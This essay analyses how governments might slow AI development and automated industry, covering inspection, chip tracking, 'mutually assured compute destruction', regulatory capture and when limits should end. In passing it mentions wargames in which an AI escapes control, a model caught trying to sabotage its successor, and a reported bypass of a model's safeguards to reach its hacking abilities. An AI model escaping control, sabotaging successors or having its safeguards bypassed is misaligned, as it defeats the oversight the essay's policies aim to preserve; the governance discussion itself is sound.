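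A secret industry would have to become large to be worth having, and by then it would be hard to conceal. Suppose a country officially lets its industry double every three years, but also runs a hidden industry that starts at 1% of the legal one's size and doubles every year. The hidden industry would be a tenth the size of the legal one after five years and match it after ten. It would then need roughly as much electricity as all the legal factories.

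Secret AI research is more worrying because it can stay in one place. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project worked out how China might run smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, how much power they would need and how fast the research would go. Alexander reports that the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. That is reassuring for a ten-year deal, but more efficient training methods would shorten the time.

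### What a cheat gains before discovery

After six years, each country in the example has four times its original industry if both keep the limit, and 64 times if both abandon it. Neither gains on the other in either case, but both are richer without the limit, so it is worth keeping only if the governments believe that such fast growth is itself dangerous. They then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better if both kept the limit, but each is tempted to cheat and fears being the only one that doesn't.

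The temptation to cheat depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed. In the table's scenario, the cheat immediately starts doubling every year while its rival keeps to the permitted rate of one doubling every three years. The last column shows how long the cheat would then have to stop growing for its rival to catch up at that permitted rate.

| Time before discovery | Cheat's lead | Halt needed to erase it |
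|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 6 months |
| 6 months | 26% | 1 year |
| 1 year | 59% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 152% | 4 years |

A 12% lead in factories would not win a war between large countries, especially if both had nuclear weapons. Quarterly inspections might therefore be enough for an agreement on industry. Binder is right that a two-year head start means four times the production if the other country does not expand, but two years of such growth would be hard to overlook.

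After discovering a breach, the honest country could drop its own limit. That would stop the cheating country from pulling further ahead but would not remove its lead, and both countries would then be growing at the speed they had agreed to avoid. A halt by the cheating country would restore the balance, but it would have to accept one. An embargo might force it to accept if it still needed imports. Against a country that needed nothing from abroad, the remaining options would be tariffs, diplomatic isolation and force.

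### Inspection and hostages in Plan A

Plan A would make force available in the hope that nobody needs to use it. The United States and China would first tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they did. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records. The owners would then have to move them to licensed data centres, where the rival country's auditors could install monitoring equipment. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

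In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that visiting auditors would not be enough, because a company could cheat between visits. Research centres would have to publish records of their work as they did it. Rival companies and foreign governments would read these records and have good reason to report anything dangerous. Data centres that served customers would not have to publish the customers' conversations.

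Kokotajlo also explains how smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If China's government did not know where smuggled chips had gone, it could not prove that they weren't in a secret laboratory. Chip tracking would therefore help China show good faith and help the United States enforce its export rules.

Inspection can reveal a breach but can't stop one, so Plan A adds "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each country destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement. Under one method, American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Under the other, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese troops could reach them, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck their own chips before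 foreign troops could seize them. He considers this less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centres near Washington.

The aim is to return both countries roughly to where they stood before the deal. Otherwise, if the deal broke down after several years, they would have much more computing power and could race to superintelligence much faster. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so expensive that nobody would use it over a tariff, but still preferable to letting a rival use AI to improve AI at explosive speed. Governments would handle lesser disputes with threats, trade restrictions and bargaining.

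This leaves a lot to the judgement of frightened governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the scheme with nuclear deterrence, in which radar shows clearly whether missiles are coming. No equivalent signal exists for dangerous AI research, about which experts notoriously disagree. A country that depended less on computing than its rival might also destroy both sides' data centres to gain an economic advantage. In a reply to the essay, one of the plan's authors says that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

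Friedman sees a further danger in making the data centres easy to destroy. Nuclear forces deter partly because some would survive a first strike. Exposed data centres would not survive one, so a government that feared losing them might act first, and a false alarm could lead to rapid destruction. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests. One commentator in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if the reason is that Canada is an easy target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could host the data centres instead. He thinks Mongolia might welcome them, since it has no AI industry and would gain some power over everyone else's.

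### The "dry tinder" objection

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson supports the general idea of Plan A but thinks its growing stock of computing power, which he calls "dry tinder", could make a breakdown of the deal catastrophic. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back AI software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

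Those speeds may be exaggerated. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong points out that some experiments take time however many chips a laboratory has. But the paper's objection still holds if the speeds are lower, because even an explosion lasting two months would leave governments little time to agree on a response.

Davidson sees three ways the threat of destruction could fail. The rival might not detect the breach within days. It might be unable to destroy the data centres quickly, since the cheating country could have disabled the electronic controls and sent troops to defend the buildings. Or it might decide not to try, which worries him most.

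In Plan A, the country that wants to punish a cheat has to strike first, so fear of retaliation protects the cheat, whereas in a nuclear standoff it deters the attacker. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could leave them alone and join the race. Destroying them might not even help China catch up, because the Americans could already have copied their best models to a safe place.

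China would also lose more of its relative strength. In the scenario's figures for 2040, it has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both sides destroyed everything outside protected storage, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States, because the stored chips are in proportion to what each country owned before the deal.

Chip factories and robots make enforcement much harder. Davidson argues that a country with intact chip factories could soon replace its data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon replace its chip factories. A rival would therefore have to destroy all three. Plan A puts chip factories and robots in special economic zones that the other side could easily destroy, but by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

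A rough calculation supports him. If data centres made up a tenth of an industry's capital and the industry doubled every year, it could replace them in less than two months by putting all its growth into rebuilding them. The need for specialised equipment and Binder's six-month delay for buildings would lengthen this, but probably not by years, so destroying data centres alone would bring only a short pause.

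A government seems unlikely to destroy the industry that feeds its people, or to invite a rival to do so, to punish a breach whose danger is uncertain. Davidson expects companies to resist fiercely, and points to Nvidia's success in lobbying against export controls on its chips. He suggests that the countries could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a breach without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

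He leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories instead, while letting AI software improve slowly. If the deal failed, a cheating country would first have to spend time building them. A government could also change its mind more easily, because it is simpler to permit factories later than to persuade people to destroy factories they already depend on. The same reasoning supports a low cap on robots from the start over a generous cap backed by a threat to blow the robots up.

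Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal "a very reasonable alternative" but gives reasons to prefer more computing power. People can destroy chips if they need to, but they can't uninvent a new method. Plentiful chips would also let companies use safer AI designs that need ten times as much computing. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than additional copies of familiar ones.

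Kokotajlo concedes that governments might be too frightened of the economic damage to act. But he argues that if they held back, they would presumably have judged the risk to be fairly low after having several years to study it. This defence is fair only if governments judge well, and he names poor decisions by regulators as his greatest concern. His answer also covers data centres but not chip factories and robots, the most difficult part of Davidson's objection.

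More participants would complicate the threat further. Kokotajlo expects the deal to grow from two countries to most major ones within a year or two. Davidson asks where Europe would put its data centres if it developed advanced AI. If some were within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country could disable all of them by itself, and Europe and China might cooperate against the United States. Robots are easier to make than advanced chips, so even more countries would be able to make them.

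### Should one country go first?

A country could also slow down without waiting for a treaty. The AI Futures Project now suggests that the United States might begin with domestic limits on AI and try to extend them abroad later. It argues partly that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Chinese developers train their models partly on answers from American models, a practice called distillation, and use methods that American researchers discovered. They could also steal models outright, because American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

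The group puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. In that year, the United States could improve its security and gain experience enforcing limits, and China might adopt similar rules. If China did not, American companies could speed up again before they lost the lead.

Kokotajlo says he would now prefer this order to the one in Plan A. His version of the rule would require companies to reserve 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and let China catch up only a little. He gives these numbers off the top of his head, so they are a weak basis for policy. Such a rule would not need China's consent, though, and would be fairly easy to check.

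The main argument against acting alone is that it can't last. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The one-year estimate could be too high if Chinese companies rely less on American research than the group believes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap.

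The copying argument is much weaker for factories. Chinese robot makers do not depend on American robot plants for their designs, and China already leads the field. If the United States alone limited itself to one doubling every three years while China doubled every year, China would pull ahead as quickly as the cheat in the table.

Unilateral American limits make more sense before AI can run factories than afterwards. While American companies are still developing that AI, slowing them down would probably delay automated industry in both the United States and China. Once China had the AI too, a cap on American robots would slow only American industry. The United States would still have good domestic reasons to license plants and test their stop controls, since an accident in Ohio would harm Americans whatever China did.

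China's lead in robots could also help the two countries reach a deal. The reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that the country that is behind usually has more reason to want a limit. China is behind in advanced AI and the United States is behind in robots, so each could accept limits where it leads in exchange for limits where it is behind. Neither has proposed this, and Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably still believe that time is on their side in both fields.

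Experience with arms control suggests that any agreement would need regular repair. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but broke down after tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen.

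They have also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Players representing the United States and China sometimes agree to shut down most of their data centres, but usually only after an AI has escaped control. In three or four games, at least one of the two governments kept a secret AI project running after agreeing. The games reflect the expectations of the people who design and play them, so they are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but they suggest that even a sincere agreement would need inspectors from its first day.

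### Where governments stand

Political interest in slowing AI grew quickly in 2026. In July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

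The letter asks for the means to slow AI but sets no limit. That probably made it easier to sign, since people who disagree about when to slow AI can still agree to build equipment to check compliance with a future deal. That equipment could take years to develop, so starting early would be useful even if governments never reached a deal.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always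 under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so inspectors would have no written terms to check.

Britain wants a broader agreement. In a Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should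 come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

None of these initiatives would limit industrial growth. A country could keep humans in control of its AI, disclose every incident and still let its robot factories double every year. But the compact's independent checks could help monitor industry if governments extended them to automated plants, because inspectors already visiting could also count the robots.

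## The risk that the controls are abused or never lifted

A government that could slow an industry through permits, inspectors and stop orders could also use them to decide which firms grow. Officials could use them to help allies, and established companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. A government, or a group of governments, could also keep these powers after the danger had passed.

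### A 90-minute deadline

In June 2026, Amazon told US officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and use its hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the Commerce Department issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched the models off for every customer. It argued that other companies' models carried the same risks and that a narrow flaw did not justify a recall.

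The restriction was temporary and the danger may have been real, but the government had no published standard for what evidence would justify such an order or who should decide. Just Security describes a suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. Nothing in this case proves that they did, but without a standard, neither side could show whether officials had treated Anthropic fairly.

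### Uniform shares or case-by-case approval

A uniform rule leaves less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on assessed risk, but concedes that a malicious government could abuse it more easily than the compute shares described earlier. A company could bribe officials under either system. But if the rule reserves 70% of computing power for customers, an auditor can prove a violation by finding that only 50% served them, whereas bias in an assessor's estimate is hard to prove.

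Experience would not reveal the bias either. Suppose a corrupt assessor puts a company's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 2%. The company would still have a 78% chance of getting through a year without causing one, compared with 89% if the estimate were right.

Using several assessors helps, though less when a company is close to the limit. If the limit were 1% and four honest assessors estimated 1.2%, a bribed fifth who answered zero would bring the average down to 0.96%. The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average, but the median would be safer here because it would stay at 1.2%.

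Case-by-case approval, however, lets assessors respond to problems at a particular company. If a company caught its model trying to sabotage its successor, assessors could insist that the company withdraw the model, whereas a uniform share would treat that company like any other. A uniform share can also favor some companies over others. A company that already uses 70% of its computing for customers would lose nothing, while a new laboratory with few customers would have to stop most of its research. A government could therefore choose the percentage to help or hurt particular companies.

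Factory rules involve the same choice. An auction of robot permits treats all bidders alike, while a licence depends on somebody's judgement of a firm's controls. An official could hurt a firm just by delaying its review. If two firms could each double in size every year and one had to wait an extra six months for its review, that firm would end up 29% smaller than its rival. Publishing how long every application took would at least make such delays visible.

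### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Two days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* modelled this power on that of the US aviation regulator. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only over those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

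Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when leading firms shape the rules to protect themselves. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the required testing and that a ten-person start-up could not handle the paperwork. He also expects limits on open models to drive business customers to companies like Anthropic. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that models would wait for approval while China went ahead.

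Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would almost certainly exempt Miller's main example, a ten-person start-up. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, though he accepts that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

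Miller's point about open models is harder to answer. Because nobody can recall published weights, a cautious agency would have to be stricter with open-weight releases. That could affect the many small firms that build on open models from companies large enough to fall under the rules. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. The thresholds also stop protecting a small firm at about the time it becomes a serious competitor.

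Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its powers weak. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, reported that Anthropic wanted shutdowns only for models poised to kill more than 50 people, with considerable discretion for AI companies. The threshold by itself is weak evidence that Anthropic retreated from its earlier position, because California's 2025 law on advanced AI also uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and in June Anthropic had recommended following that law's definition of catastrophic risk.

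OpenAI's proposal raises a similar concern. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that the proposal explains how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how risk would be measured or who would assess it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Lobbying could explain that pattern, but so could legislators' preference for measures they know companies can carry out. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

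Free permits would probably be the most valuable favour a government could give a firm in an automated industry. If the government gave them out in proportion to the robots each firm already owned, a firm with 10,000 robots would receive permits worth $2 billion at Plan A's price of $200,000, while a new competitor would have to buy all of its permits. Auctioning every permit would avoid that gift. Licensing also favours large firms, though less obviously, because a $1 million review adds $10,000 per robot for a firm with 100 robots and only $10 for one with 100,000. Fees that rise with a firm's size would reduce the difference.

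### A coalition that keeps control

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would create a more lasting concentration of power. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the limits on chips and research. Countries outside the treaty could not have unsupervised chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence. Governments would track chips and training runs. They would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

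Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. But they consider the present course far more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. A treaty would leave time to build institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, shared control between countries and transparency.

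Their comparison of the treaty with a largely unregulated race is persuasive if superintelligence is close and a few people could control it. If AI progress stalled instead, the treaty would have averted little, but the monitoring would remain. Domestic rules on testing and ownership might also reduce the concentration of power, with less surveillance. Keeping the council small makes the treaty easy to amend, but it lets two governments decide what everyone else may do with advanced computing. Both would have a commercial reason to keep others behind.

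Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a useful safeguard that a council led by the United States and China would lack. He hopes every country will eventually join, but existing members would judge whether applicants qualified, so they could raise the standards to keep out a competitor.

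The argument about superintelligence applies only indirectly to factories. A cap on robots would not stop a company from building a superintelligent AI, so the need to prevent that cannot justify intrusive monitoring under the cap. The cap might still prevent one firm or army from gaining overwhelming physical power. Amodei cites the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state, and he argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

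### Build the power early or wait?

Calero describes two opposing views in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* One is that governments should introduce a weak slowdown early, when it is easier to accept, and tighten or loosen it as evidence arrives. The other is that a government given this power would use it even where another measure would work better.

The AI Futures Project favours starting early with trials, because officials would gain experience and a first rule would make later ones easier to adopt. Governments that wait for a clear sign of danger might change their minds, or might not agree that the sign has appeared until AI is even more dangerous. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will emerge, and that chips become harder to track as they spread.

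Amodei says he did not support binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policies, which it could rewrite more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. By November he was also calling for speed limits on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His shift could show that rules can follow the evidence, or that each new power makes the next one easier to request.

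The order against Fable 5 weakens the case for waiting to create new powers. The US government had no law designed for dangerous AI models, yet it used export controls to stop one within hours. Without a new power, a government can still act through existing ones, which may come with fewer protections. This supports writing the procedures early, but not necessarily imposing a cap then. A legislature could set up inspections, deadlines and appeals now and require a separate vote before any limit on growth took effect.

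The United States may soon face this choice. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill.

### Courts and limits on discretion

The Anthropic framework offers legislators several protections to choose from. One would make the agency sue a company instead of punishing it directly. Another would restrict the agency to a list of violations:

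- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

If a catastrophe seemed imminent, an order could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies could ask for fast judicial review.

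Lifting a freeze quickly would matter even more for factories. A firm that could double in size every year would end up about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been after a one-month freeze, but 75% smaller if a court took two years to reverse the freeze.

The list of violations also has drawbacks. An agency that noticed a danger the evaluators had missed could not act on its own assessment. Much of the discretion would pass to the evaluators, and companies would look for lenient ones. The Anthropic framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

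Legal rights also give less protection when the other side has much better AI. Amodei proposes that any person or organisation facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A small manufacturer that was refused a licence could then use AI to check the regulator's reasoning, though it would still need the evidence the regulator had used.

### When the limit should end

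New York's pause ends when a study is finished and Delaware's programme ends after 30 months, but the Wells Fargo cap ended only when the Federal Reserve was satisfied. A fixed date protects firms from officials who never want to give up their power, but it may arrive while the danger is still growing.

Legislators could let officials extend the limit's expiry date, but extensions can become routine. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Requiring the legislature to vote on each extension would be a stronger check, but a minority able to block the vote could then let the limit lapse at a dangerous time.

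Published criteria for lifting a limit tie its end to the reason it was imposed. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment and broadly agree on methods for superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting the conditions could take decades, and each added condition makes the restrictions less likely to be lifted. If five independent conditions each had an even chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be about 3%.

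Some dangers may never pass, and Calero notes that society might then need a permanent speed limit. In that case, a permanent law with regular public reviews would be more honest than one with an end date. The reviews should weigh the harm the limit prevents against its drawbacks, because an agency that only had to show that some danger remained could justify the limit forever.

An automatic end date is riskier for limits on AI research than for limits on factories, because companies can reassign chips faster than they can build plants. But growth could jump when either kind of limit ends, so a limit on robots should loosen gradually. Suppose a law lets the number of robots grow by 25% a year for five years. It could then allow 50% in the sixth year and 75% in the seventh before ending completely. If the number of robots would otherwise double each year, it would grow about 2.6-fold over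 those two years instead of fourfold, and the legislature would have two more years to renew the limit.
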